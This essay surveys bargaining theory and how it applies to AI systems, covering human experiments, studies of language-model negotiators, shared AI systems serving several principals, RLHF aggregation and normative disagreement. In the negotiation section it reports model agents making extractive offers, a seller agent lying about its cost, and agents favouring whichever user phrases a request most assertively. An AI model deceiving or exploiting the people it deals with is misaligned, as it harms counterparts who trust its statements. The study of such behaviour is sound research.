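DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, disputes this ratio. He argues that we should plausibly expect agents' decisions to be much more correlated with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. In Finnveden's formula, if each side had only a tenth as much influence over the other side as over its own, the product of how efficiently they can help each other would have to exceed 100, rather than the 6 in Finnveden's example. Only deals with extraordinary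 gains would meet that threshold.

Jim makes a related argument in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, a 2023 draft he later posted with a warning that it may not reflect his current views. He thinks a person's decisions depend on so many details, such as their mood and who presented an argument to them, that they are rarely linked to anyone else's. That alone wouldn't prevent a deal, because it could weaken the links to like-minded agents just as much. But he also argues that agents similar enough to be linked will mostly have similar values, and that we can't predict the values of the rest. Someone who tries to help the rest would then be more likely to waste resources than to gain from the compromise.

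Oesterheld concedes that we can't currently work out what such a compromise would recommend on questions like abortion or mass surveillance, though he thinks we have some clues about what distant agents value. Finnveden mentions broader rules that Lukas Gloor has recommended, such as avoiding actions that are very harmful according to other value systems. Following a rule like this takes much less knowledge than deciding how to help, and often requires little sacrifice. If Jim is right about how little we can learn, a compromise with distant agents probably can't be much more specific than this kind of rule.

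## Experiments on how much the parties should know about each other

Telling the parties more about each other can help them find better deals, but it can also change what they demand. Experiments with people show the effect on demands most clearly, because the experimenters could reveal facts that did not make any new deals possible.

### Knowing the other side's prize

In a 1975 experiment by Nydegger and Owen, ten pairs of students divided 60 poker chips, each worth 1 cent to one student and 2 cents to the other. All ten pairs split them 40 to 20, so that each student got 40 cents. If utility is proportional to money, the Nash solution is 30 chips each, because doubling one party's utilities doesn't change the division it predicts. Roth and Malouf (1982) review this result in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* and describe their own 1979 experiment, which didn't need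 to assume that utility is proportional to money.

Their players divided lottery tickets. A player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning a personal prize and otherwise got nothing. If losing has a utility of 0 and winning has a utility of 1, a 40% share of the tickets has a utility of 0.4, however the player feels about risk. The size of the prize doesn't affect these utilities, so Nash's rule predicts an equal split of the tickets even when the prizes differ.

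Each player played four games against different opponents, writing to them anonymously from a computer terminal. Both players knew both prizes in eleven pairs, and each knew only their own prize in the other eight. The table shows the first player's average lead, in percentage points of the tickets.

| Prizes (first player, second player) | Most the second player could get | Lead when both knew both prizes | Lead when each knew only their own |
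|---|---|---|---|
| $1, $1 | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1, $1 | 60% | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25, $3.75 | 100% | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25, $3.75 | 60% | 21.6 | 2.5 |

In the last two games, the players needed to split the tickets 75 to 25 to equalise their expected winnings. When the second player faced no limit, players who knew both prizes moved about 70% of the way from an equal split to that one, although pairs varied widely. Players who knew only their own prize stayed close to an equal split of the tickets.

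Knowing both prizes did not change any player's utility for tickets, but it probably gave the player with the smaller prize an argument for a larger share. A split of 67 to 33 in that player's favor reduced the pair's total expected winnings to about $2.07, from $2.50 with an equal split.

The second row is relevant to the dispute about irrelevant alternatives. With the 60% limit, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give the first player a lead of 25 points, but the actual lead was close to zero, so Nash's axiom predicted the result well here.

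The players who split equally in the last column may have bargained as Nash's theory predicts, or they may have simply divided whatever they were bargaining over equally. In a new experiment in 1982, Roth and Malouf found that people with partial information systematically violated Nash's axiom about units of utility. This makes it less likely that his theory explains the equal splits.

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, tried to separate the effects of giving particular facts to particular bargainers. They found that some of these effects depend on whether the information is common knowledge. To see why this could happen, suppose Ada asks for more tickets because her prize is smaller. If she doesn't know that Ben has seen both prizes, he can pretend not to believe her.

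### Ten language models in three markets

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) compared how language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, bargain at different levels of disclosure. They tested ten models from OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). In most tests, copies of the same model bargained with each other, each instructed to get as much as possible for itself. The researchers used the same markets at every level of disclosure.

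| Market | Least information | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents trade two resources | Own values | Also which resource the other prefers | Also the other's exact values |
| A seller and a buyer agree on a price | Own cost or value, and the range of possible ones | Also whether some price would benefit both | Also the other's exact cost or value |
| Three sellers and three buyers submit prices | Own cost or value | Also the order of sellers by cost and buyers by value | Also everyone's exact costs and values |

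"Coarse" therefore means a ranking in the first market, a yes-or-no answer in the second and an ordering of the participants in the third. A result about one may not hold for the others.

In the trading market, each agent had plenty of the resource that the other preferred. They could exchange up to eight messages, and each pair traded in 90 versions of the market. The table shows the gains that some of the models achieved, as a percentage of the largest possible total.

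| Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

### How exact values can reduce the total

One market that fits this design shows how more information could do harm. Ada has three units of X and one of Y, while Ben has one of X and three of Y. A unit of X is worth 5 to Ada and 55 to Ben, and a unit of Y is worth 95 to Ada and 45 to Ben.

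| Ada gives | Ben gives | Ada's gain | Ben's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 X | 3 Y | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| 3 X | 2 Y | 175 | 75 | 250 |
| 3 X | 1 Y | 80 | 120 | 200 |

If Ada and Ben know only each other's rankings, they can be sure that swapping one unit of X for one unit of Y helps both. Repeating this swap until Ada runs out of X leads to the first row, which has the largest total. If Ben knows Ada's exact values, he can also see something her ranking wouldn't tell him, that she would still gain by giving all her X for a single unit of Y. Compared with the first row, that trade raises his gain by 90 and lowers hers by 190.

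Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer extractive if it raises the proposer's gain but lowers both the other agent's gain and the total. In the 30 of 90 markets where the second agent had more to gain from such trades, GPT-6 Sol made 0.63 extractive counteroffers per negotiation with rankings and 1.50 with exact values. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total, and the first agent's fell by 22.5.

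The agent that lost was the one with more to gain from trading. In these 30 markets, as in Ada and Ben's, the first agent has the stronger preference and gets 77% of the total gain on average from a complete exchange. The overall score of GPT-6 Sol's agents suggests that they came close to complete exchanges when they had rankings. If so, giving them exact values changed the division from about 77 and 23 to about 54 and 34, which is more equal but adds up to a smaller total.

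This makes it less clear that the change was for the worse. In Ada and Ben's market, the Nash solution without lotteries is the second row, where the product of the gains is 13,125, compared with 8,100 in the first row and 9,600 in the third. Some offers that count as extractive therefore bring the parties closer to the Nash solution. Adding up the gains also assumes that a unit of Ada's utility is worth as much as a unit of Ben's. If both utilities are amounts of money, the smaller total is a real waste, since Ada could have taken all the Y and paid Ben. But the agents had no money to pay each other.

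Erdogan and colleagues varied the opportunity to extract, not the agents' power. Neither agent had a better alternative to a deal, and both sent the same number of messages. The trading results are therefore not direct evidence on whether a coarse summary of a weaker party's preferences is enough. Both agents also received the same kind of information, whereas a mediator might know one party well and the other only roughly.

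Claude Sonnet 5 did better with exact values than with rankings because it made better offers. Both agents gained on average, regardless of which had more opportunity to extract. Claude Sonnet 5 had more room to improve than GPT-6 Sol, which already reached almost the maximum with rankings. GPT-6 Luna made more extractive counteroffers with exact values but still achieved a larger total, so more of these counteroffers do not always lead to a worse result.

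Single conversations can be misleading. In one that Erdogan and colleagues reproduce in full, two Claude Sonnet 5 agents reach the maximum with rankings but only 75% of it with exact values, the opposite of the model's average pattern.

### Settling a single price

When a seller and a buyer bargain over one good, trading at any price between her cost and his value creates the same total gain. What they know about each other can therefore affect only whether they agree and how they divide the gain.

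Knowing the other side's limit should be most useful to someone who can make a final offer. Erdogan and colleagues tested this by allowing only two messages, so one agent named a price and the other could only accept or refuse. When GPT-5.1 sellers made the offer, their average share of the gain in completed deals rose from 68.8% with coarse information to 97.3% with full information. When they could only respond, their share fell from 27.4% to 0.4%.

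Exact information was of little use to an agent that couldn't make an offer. When only the seller had it, the seller did better than with coarse information in all ten models if it made the offer, but no better in nine of them if the buyer did. Ben's worry about revealing how much water he needs is therefore justified if Ada makes the last offer and behaves like these models.

The final message could only accept or refuse, so the agent that started also made the last offer, whether the talks had four messages or six. Delay carried no penalty, so in theory a selfish agent that starts and knows the other's limit can get nearly everything, however long the talks last. Grok 4.7 sellers came close when they started talks of six messages, getting 98.7% of the gain.

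Most of the other models divided the gain more evenly when they could exchange more messages. Erdogan and colleagues measured this by multiplying the two parties' gains and scaling the product so that an equal split scores 1. An 80–20 split scores 0.64 and a 95–5 split 0.19. With full information, the average score for agreements rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six for Claude Opus 5.5, and from 0.06 to 0.83 for GPT-6 Sol.

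When Grok 4.7 had six messages, full information raised its agreement rate from 80% to 100% but lowered the average score of its agreements from 0.89 to 0.17. If failed talks count as 0, full information raised the scores of seven models and lowered those of GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7.

Full information helped most when there was little to gain from trading. In one negotiation, the seller's cost was 35 and the buyer's value was 41.4. Both knew that some price would suit them both, but costs and values could be anywhere from 20 to 100, so they had to find the narrow range between 35 and 41.4. The seller asked for 70 and later 55, while the buyer offered 32. The buyer, a copy of Claude Sonnet 5, then accepted 55, although it had written in its reasoning that it should refuse. A safeguard blocked the trade, and both got nothing.

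Exact information also makes some lies impossible. In another negotiation, where each side knew only its own number, a seller with a cost of 22.4 told a buyer with a value of 26.6 that 25 was below its cost. The buyer thought the cost was probably above 25 and offered 26. The seller refused that too, and they missed a deal that would have benefited both.

Erdogan and colleagues also paired four of the models with each other. When the possible gain was at most 15, full information raised the average scores of all six pairings by 8 to 78 points out of 100. When the possible gain was above 35, full information lowered the average scores of the three pairings that included GPT-5.1 by 13 to 28 points and raised those of the other three by 2 to 9.

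### Demands that don't fit together

In the auction, the three buyers and three sellers each submit one price, without discussion. The auctioneer matches the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. If a pair's bid is at least as high as its asking price, the pair trades at the price halfway between the two.

Full information lowered the total gain for nine of the ten models. Claude Opus 5.5's gain fell from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum and Grok 4.7's from 97.4% to 62.1%, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell only from 93.6% to 92.0%. The auctioneer still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but many pairs did not trade because the seller asked for more than the buyer bid. If every pair with something to gain had traded, each model would have achieved more than 99% of the maximum.

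Suppose a buyer values the good at 80 and it costs the seller 30, so there are 50 units to divide. If the buyer knows the seller's cost, he may bid 50 and hope to keep 30 units. If the seller knows the buyer's value, she may ask for 60 and also hope to keep 30. Together they demand 60 units, so they don't trade. This is almost the Nash demand game, in which two sensible demands can easily add up to more than there is to divide. Agents with coarse information have more reason to be cautious, because they don't know how much there is to demand.

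As with a single seller and buyer, the effect depended on how much the parties stood to gain. When every worthwhile trade would have gained at least 35 units, full information reduced the number of trades for nine models. When the least valuable worthwhile trade would have gained only 2 to 8 units, several models, including GPT-6 Sol, completed more trades with full information. Parties who know they have little to divide also know that a greedy demand will probably fail.

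### More resources, more talk or a mediator

Rankings became less useful when there were more resources to trade. With ten resources instead of two, exact values led to better deals than rankings in nine of the ten models, and GPT-6 Sol did about equally well with both. GPT-5.1's gains rose from 63.8% of the maximum with rankings to 80.4% with exact values.

With two resources, the agents could reach the largest total if each handed over everything it had more of. With ten, this plan achieved only 43% to 72% of the maximum, because some of those transfers reduced the total. A ranking of the other agent's ten resources doesn't show which transfers reduce it.

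Adding resources also changed how easily one agent could exploit the other, so the number of resources may not explain the whole reversal. The test used only twelve markets of each size, and six of these were copies with the names of two resources swapped. Still, the result fits the theory well, and most real negotiations probably have more than two issues.

Longer conversation can partly replace disclosure. Erdogan and colleagues extended the talks from two messages to twelve in six of the two-resource markets. GPT-5.1's gains rose by 30.6 percentage points when each agent knew only its own values, but by only 2.8 points when both had exact values. Eight of the ten models benefited more from longer talks with the least information than with full information.

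With two resources, adding a mediator reversed the results. In a test with four of the models, a third copy of the model was told to propose the trade with the largest total, which each agent could privately accept or refuse. With exact values, the mediator achieved almost the maximum total. When the agents negotiated directly in the same 30 markets, all four models did better with rankings than with exact values.

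This result supports giving exact values to a mediator rather than to the other party, but it doesn't support giving the mediator only a coarse summary. With rankings, the agents achieved more by talking to each other than through the mediator, who couldn't ask them questions. The mediator also had a different goal and different instructions from the agents, so more changed than who had the information. A mediator who starts with a ranking and asks questions might do better than either arrangement.

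### How much a short interview reveals

In all these markets, each agent knew its own values exactly, but an agent that represents a person usually has to find out what that person wants. In *Project Swap* (2026), Anthropic's more controlled sequel to its *Project Deal*, employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away. Each employee chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read, and an agent based on Claude then traded books for them with the other employees' agents.

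The participants also ranked ten books, which let Anthropic check how well the agents understood them. After a five-minute chat, an agent put two books in the same order as its person 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Anthropic concludes that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their people. When Anthropic reran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected an agent's results more than its instructions did.

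Anthropic calls 61% surprisingly good for such a short conversation. That seems fair, but we can estimate how much value such an agent would miss. Suppose that how much a person would enjoy each book and how much the agent thinks they would enjoy it both follow bell curves, with a correlation of r. The chance that person and agent put two books in the same order is then

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A match of 61% means that r is about 0.34. If the agent picks the book it considers best, the person's expected gain in enjoyment over a random book is r times the gain they would get from a perfectly informed agent's choice, regardless of how many books there are.

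| Pairs of books in the right order | Share of the possible improvement over a random book |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 61% | 34% |
| 75% | 71% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% |

On this estimate, a summary can contain many small mistakes and still be nearly as good as exact knowledge. An agent that gets 90% of pairs right loses only 5% of the possible improvement. But an agent that gets 61% right loses about two thirds of it, and raising its accuracy to 75% would roughly double the improvement it achieves.

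The calculation assumes that tastes follow a bell curve, which real tastes may not. It also leaves out the trading itself, where an agent may be unable to get the book it wants. If other agents want the same book, it also matters how accurately the agent knows the person's second and third choices.

The case for coarse summaries depends on a short interview revealing the large differences, even if it misses the small ones. With r at 0.34, an agent would correctly pick which of two books a person would enjoy more 52% of the time if the person's enjoyment of them differed by a fifth of a standard deviation, and only about 70% of the time even with a large difference of two standard deviations. A mediator who relies on a five-minute chat may therefore need to ask again about the few things that matter most to the deal.

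## One AI system that serves parties with different values

Ada and Ben could share one AI system, as a couple might share a household robot, instead of each sending an agent to negotiate. They would then bargain before the system acts, and might agree on a policy (a rule for what the system will do after anything it might observe) or on a merged utility function for it to maximise. Either way, their power appears as weights on their utilities.

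In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers larger parties, such as two nations that could either share a very powerful AI system or race to build rival ones. A race would leave each nation less time to make its own system safe, so Critch wants to make sharing easier to negotiate.

### Adding up the parties' utilities

The usual argument for a weighted sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) calls it the seminal work on combining preferences under risk. It assumes that Ada, Ben and the system all choose between lotteries consistently, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. It also assumes that the system respects any preference they share. *Measure of Morality* (2025) divides this second assumption into two. If Ada and Ben are both indifferent between two lotteries, the system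 must be indifferent too, and if one of them prefers a lottery and the other doesn't mind, the system must prefer it. Under these assumptions, the system has to maximise

w × Ada's utility + (1 − w) × Ben's utility

for some weight w between 0 and 1.

Other formulas can choose an outcome that both parties like less than an available alternative. Suppose the system scores each outcome by the product of the two parties' utilities and maximises the average score. A division that gives Ada and Ben 0.4 each scores 0.16. A coin toss that gives one of them 1 and the other 0 has an average score of 0, because the product is 0 whoever wins. The system therefore chooses the division, although Ada and Ben both expect 0.5 from the coin toss and would prefer it.

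The Nash solution avoids this mistake by multiplying the parties' expected utilities, so the coin toss scores 0.25. But it violates the theorem's first assumption. If Ada and Ben both want the same house, it ranks tossing a coin above giving the house to either of them, and a consistent chooser never prefers a lottery to every one of its prizes. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum gives the coin toss the same score as giving Ada the house. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a fair decision-maker should prefer the toss, which seems right to many people.

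The theorem's assumptions don't have to hold exactly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a system that only slightly violates the parties' shared preferences still maximises something close to a weighted sum. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises a more basic objection to the use of utilities. It argues that a single score for everything a person values is reasonable for a narrow task, such as buying groceries, but not for an assistant that acts across someone's whole life.

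Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't determine how much weight each party gets. The outcome that maximizes the weighted sum of utilities can depend on the units each party uses, whereas the Nash solution does not. If Ben multiplies all his utilities by three, his preferences count three times as much in the sum unless the parties cut his weight to a third.

### When a weight of 0.51 gives Ada everything

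Suppose Ada and Ben want the same resource, value it linearly, and agree on a weight of 0.51 for Ada. If she gets a share a, the weighted sum of their payoffs is 0.51a + 0.49(1 − a), or 0.49 + 0.02a. This is largest when a is 1, so Ada gets everything. The Nash solution with a bargaining weight of 0.51 gives her 0.51 of the resource. The table compares the two rules in the two-resource example, with Ada's payoff first.

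| Priorities | Ada's weight | Weighted sum | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 0.51 | 1, 0 | 0.51, 0.49 |
| p = 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80 |
| p = 0.8 | 0.81 | 1, 0 | 0.81, 0.76 |
| p = 0.8 | 0.90 | 1, 0 | 0.90, 0.40 |

When priorities differ, the weighted sum and the Nash solution both give each party its favourite resource for weights from 1 − p to p. Just above p, the weighted sum takes all of Y from Ben, while the Nash solution takes only a little.

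The parties could try to settle the deal first and then work out which weights produce it. At the Nash solution, each party's weight in the sum of utilities is proportional to its bargaining weight divided by its gain. In Tomasik's compromise at equal odds, the welfarists gain 10.8 and the ecologists 13.1, so a weight of 0.55 on the welfarists' utility selects the same compromise. The weights select a single deal here because the frontier is curved. On a straight frontier, the calculation gives equal weights whatever the deal, and these don't select one because every division then has the same sum.

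Critch suggests adjusting the utilities very slightly so that the frontier curves. For example, we could subtract 0.02 times the square of each party's share from its utility. A weight of 0.51 then gives Ada 99% of the resource, and she gets 51% only if her weight is 0.5002. The parties could then aim for a particular division, but they would have to set the weights very precisely, and the weights would no longer be a natural measure of power.

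Critch also warns that efficiency is not enough to make a shared system acceptable. A system that maximises Ada's utility and ignores Ben is efficient, but Ben would rather have his own system. The weights therefore have to leave both parties better off than their fallbacks would.

### Setting the scale by what control is worth

In *Gains from trade*, Stuart Armstrong describes a project at the Future of Humanity Institute that looked for a single way to resolve negotiations. A weighted sum of the parties' utilities seemed correct to the participants, but every way of setting the weights had problems. One method scales each party's utility from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best, which ignores power. In Armstrong's example, a republic that spans the galaxy negotiates with a slug that owns at most one leaf, and this method would give the slug a sizeable part of the galaxy's production.

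He proposes rescaling each party's utility so that 0 is what it has without a deal and 1 is what it would have if it controlled all the other party's decisions. Controlling the slug would gain the republic one leaf, so one leaf counts as 1 for the republic. The slug would have to gain a galaxy's worth of leaves to reach 1. The two then maximise the sum of their rescaled utilities, and the republic gets its way on almost everything.

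The essay's commenters tried less extreme cases. Suppose Ada owns 51 units, Ben owns 49, and both value units linearly. Control over Ben is worth 49 to Ada and control over Ada is worth 51 to Ben, so each unit counts 1/49 for her and 1/51 for him. This is the same as giving Ada a weight of 0.51, and she gets all 100 units. If Ben had owned 51, he would have got everything. Another commenter points out that in the original case Ada would refuse an offer of 10 more units if it also brought Ben 14, because he would then have 63 units to her 61 and would get them all.

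A party can also gain by getting little value from additional resources. Suppose Ada and Ben own one unit each, and Ben values another 0.9 units at only 0.1 in total and anything beyond that at nothing. Control over Ada is then worth 0.1 to him, so the rule multiplies his utility by ten and gives him 1.9 of the two units, and he gains 0.1 while Ada loses 0.9.

Armstrong accepts that maximising a sum along a straight frontier usually leads to one end of it. He argues that someone who doesn't know whom they will meet should still accept the rule, because they can expect to gain more from the deals that favour them than they lose from the others. But this depends on whom they are likely to meet. If Ada owns 50 units and is equally likely to meet someone with 51 or someone with 1, she ends up with nothing half the time and 51 units the other half, an average of 25.5 compared with the 50 she started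 with. Armstrong replies that he was assuming complete ignorance about the other party, but most parties have some idea whether they are richer or poorer than the people they deal with.

The simplest fix is to allow only deals that benefit both parties. Ada and Ben would then keep their 51 and 49 units, as they would under the Nash solution. Armstrong mentions this fix but expects it to do worse on average. The Nash solution does seem to take relative power into account, because what each party owns affects the disagreement point, although Armstrong says it has no concept of relative power.

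### When the parties expect different things

A fixed weight has another problem if Ada and Ben disagree about what is likely to happen. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of two people who disagree about the colour of a cake that their robot will divide. A disagreement about the weather raises the same problem. Suppose Ada thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.9 and Ben thinks it is 0.1. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30.

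If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Ada when it rains and to Ben when it stays dry, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the weather, although neither cares about the weather itself.

No fixed weight can produce it. If the robot's weight on Ada's utility is above 2/3, it always gives her the whole cake. If the weight is below 1/3, it always gives the whole cake to Ben, and if the weight is in between, it always splits the cake. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two choices tie and the robot could choose between them according to the weather, but one party would still have an expected utility of no more than 20.

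To find a rule that works, we have to look at the parties' expectations before the robot sees anything. They could let chance choose between two policies at the start, so the set of expected payoffs is convex. Every efficient policy therefore maximises a weighted sum of the payoffs that Ada and Ben expect at the start, each according to their own beliefs. With equal weights, this sum is

0.5 × (0.9 × Ada's payoff if it rains + 0.1 × Ada's payoff if it is dry) + 0.5 × (0.1 × Ben's payoff if it rains + 0.9 × Ben's payoff if it is dry)

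The robot's choice after rain affects only the payoffs for rain, which are weighted 0.45 for Ada and 0.05 for Ben. Once it rains, the robot must therefore act as if the weights were 0.9 and 0.1, so it gives Ada the cake. If it stays dry, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9.

In general, the system multiplies each party's initial weight by the probability that party assigned to everything the system has observed, then rescales the weights to sum to one. This is the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule, which makes a hypothesis more probable when it predicts the evidence well, but here it determines how much the system does for each party. If Ada and Ben always assign the same probabilities, the weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's fixed sum.

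Small disagreements about probabilities can add up to a large change in weight. Suppose Ada gives rain a probability of 0.6 every day and Ben gives it 0.4. If it rains on 18 of the next 30 days, as Ada expects, her weight rises from 0.5 to 0.92.

The system must also judge what helps each party by that party's own beliefs, updated on what the system has observed. If Ben thinks there is water under the north field and Ada thinks it is under the south field, a system looking for water for Ben should start in the north.

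### Is the bet worth making?

Ada and Ben both expect 27, but they can't both be right. If the true chance of rain is 0.5, each gets 15 on average, compared with 20 from splitting the cake. Ada does better than a split only if the chance of rain is above 2/3, and Ben only if it is below 1/3. For any chance in between, the bet they both want leaves both worse off on average. An arbitrator whose own forecast falls in that range could reasonably refuse to arrange it.

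Differing beliefs cause problems for group decisions. Hylland and Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that a group can't, in general, combine its members' beliefs and values separately and still respect what they all prefer. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) belongs to the same literature.

Critch assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and still sees no reason to change its own. This is a strong assumption, because Ada should probably wonder why Ben is so confident that it will stay dry. If he has seen a forecast that she hasn't, she may do better to ask for it than to bet against him. Critch suggests that she could give up some of her weight in exchange for information like this.

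Honesty is a problem here too, because a party may gain by misreporting its beliefs. In the cake example, if Ada claims that the chance of rain is 50%, her weight will be 0.83 after rain and 0.36 if it stays dry. She still gets the whole cake when it rains, but now she also gets half when it doesn't, so she expects 29 instead of 27. Ben expects only 18, less than he would get from a split. A reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), which develops Critch's rule, thought that the parties would have an interest in reporting their beliefs accurately, but this example suggests otherwise. The parties may also lie about their values, a problem that *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) raises for robots that serve several people.

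### The party that loses the bet

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested the rule in a small simulated grid world. A system moves around the grid on behalf of two parties, its principals. The first wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ground is slippery and each move fails with probability 0.2.

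When every move succeeded, the system first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. Each success cuts the second principal's weight by a fifth relative to the first's, so after eight successes this relative weight is down to 17% of its original value. On slippery ground, the first move failed. The first principal had given this a probability of 0, so its weight immediately fell to 0 and could never recover. This is a severe penalty for slight overconfidence, and a reason never to give the system a belief held with complete certainty.

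Desai and colleagues also estimated how much the second principal, which lost out, would expect to get at each stage, according to its own beliefs. Its expectations stayed high until the system turned round, then fell sharply. The researchers acknowledge that parties in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

After it rains, Ben would also stop the robot and insist on half the cake if he could. He accepted the policy because he expected 27, but now he gets nothing. Ada would do the same after a dry day, so if both can withdraw freely, they split the cake whatever the weather and lose the whole expected gain from the bet.

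Now suppose a party that withdraws gets only 10. The robot can keep the loser from withdrawing by leaving them a quarter of the cake. If a quarter is worth 10 and three quarters are worth 25, each party expects 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5 at the start. They keep half of the expected gain from betting. A shared system can therefore settle bets between parties who can't fully commit, but only if the bets are small enough that the loser has no reason to withdraw.

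Critch and Russell recognise that the benefits depend on the principals still upholding the contract after the system has settled their bets. A court can enforce a contract between two companies, but perhaps nobody can enforce one between two nations that share a powerful AI system. A nation whose weight has fallen to 0.1 may be as able to sabotage the system as it was at the start, and it now has much less reason not to. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) develops contracts for AI agents that negotiate and carry out their own terms, but a contract would also have to bind principals who control the system from outside.

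A second reviewer of the 2018 paper doubted that people would accept the rule, because people often prefer a fair deal to an efficient one that favours the other side. They may also be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely enough for the system to use.

### Where the weights come from in recent systems

Recent research on systems with several principals mostly concerns language models, and the weights usually come from an organisation's rules or from training data. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe the system's aim as a weighted sum of its users' utilities, subject to rules about authority and privacy. Someone outside the system sets the weights. In one of their tests, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of new models while an engineer asks to continue, and the system is supposed to follow the more senior person.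 This rule is more one-sided than a weight of 0.51, because the system follows the senior person's instruction however little is at stake for them.

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models and found that even leading ones often failed to keep their priorities stable when users' aims conflicted. They suggest that a model without an explicit rule may favour whoever words their request most assertively. If so, assertiveness gives users power that nobody agreed to. They tested only fixed rules and left the general problem of weighing users' preferences to future work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that deciding whether the developer, the operator or the user takes precedence isn't a purely technical choice.

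Developers also combine people's preferences when they train a model on ratings of its answers. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a single score to everyone's comparisons and train the model to produce answers that score higher. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this implicitly combines preferences by a rule that can resemble the Borda count, a voting method that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another. Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40, so B wins although 60 of the 100 people rank A first.

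*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) cites work showing that standard methods frequently go against the majority in this way. That isn't necessarily a fault, since 40 people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. A greater concern is that a group's power depends on how many raters belong to it, and the raters may not be representative. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that RLHF doesn't generally correct for this. Once training settles, slightly increasing each source's influence would have effects on total welfare that average out to zero. But if more influence for one source would raise welfare as much as more influence for another would lower it, shifting weight from the second to the first would still raise welfare.

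Training can give each of two groups part of what it wants. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on its own outputs, keeping those that two groups prefer. If the groups' tastes are far enough apart, the model ends up at the weighted Nash solution. A group with a weight of 0.51 then gets the outputs it likes 51% of the time, whereas maximizing a weighted sum would give it those outputs every time. If their tastes are closer, the model gradually moves to a single compromise between them.

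Other researchers try to avoid choosing one agreement for everyone. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts this work by three aims. A model can present the range of reasonable views, adopt whichever view a user asks for, or give each answer as often as people in a population would. These are good options for a chatbot, since Ada and Ben can each get their own answer. They are much less useful when the system has to divide a cake or run a shared household, because it can take only one action.

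The parties can also keep separate systems. *MPAC* (2026) proposes a protocol for agents whose principals have no authority over one another, such as the smart-home agents of residents who disagree about the heating. The principals then don't have to agree on weights in advance, but their agents have to resolve each conflict as it arises.

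## Learning agents that disagree about what is fair

Suppose Ada and Ben each train an AI system to cooperate and seek a fair deal. The two systems may still fail to agree, because there is more than one reasonable idea of what is fair. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call this problem normative disagreement.

They contrast bargaining problems with social dilemmas, such as the prisoner's dilemma. In a social dilemma, each agent is tempted to defect, but there is only one obvious way to cooperate. Agents that learned to cooperate in separate training runs will therefore usually do the same thing when they meet. In a bargaining problem, several outcomes count as cooperation, and the agents prefer different ones.

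### Two fair ways to choose a concert

Their simplest example is a version of the game Bach or Stravinsky. Ada and Ben want to go to a concert together, but each has to choose a concert without consulting the other. The table lists Ada's payoff first.

| | Ben chooses Bach | Ben chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Ada chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ada chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The Bach concert gives Ada and Ben a larger total payoff than the Stravinsky concert, 5 compared with 4, but the worse-off person gets 2 at Stravinsky and only 1 at Bach. If they can both see the same coin toss, they can let it decide where they go. Their average payoffs are then 3 and 1.5, which is the Nash bargaining solution. If Ada's agent maximises the total and Ben's agent maximises the worse-off person's payoff, they go to different concerts and get nothing, although neither agent is selfish.

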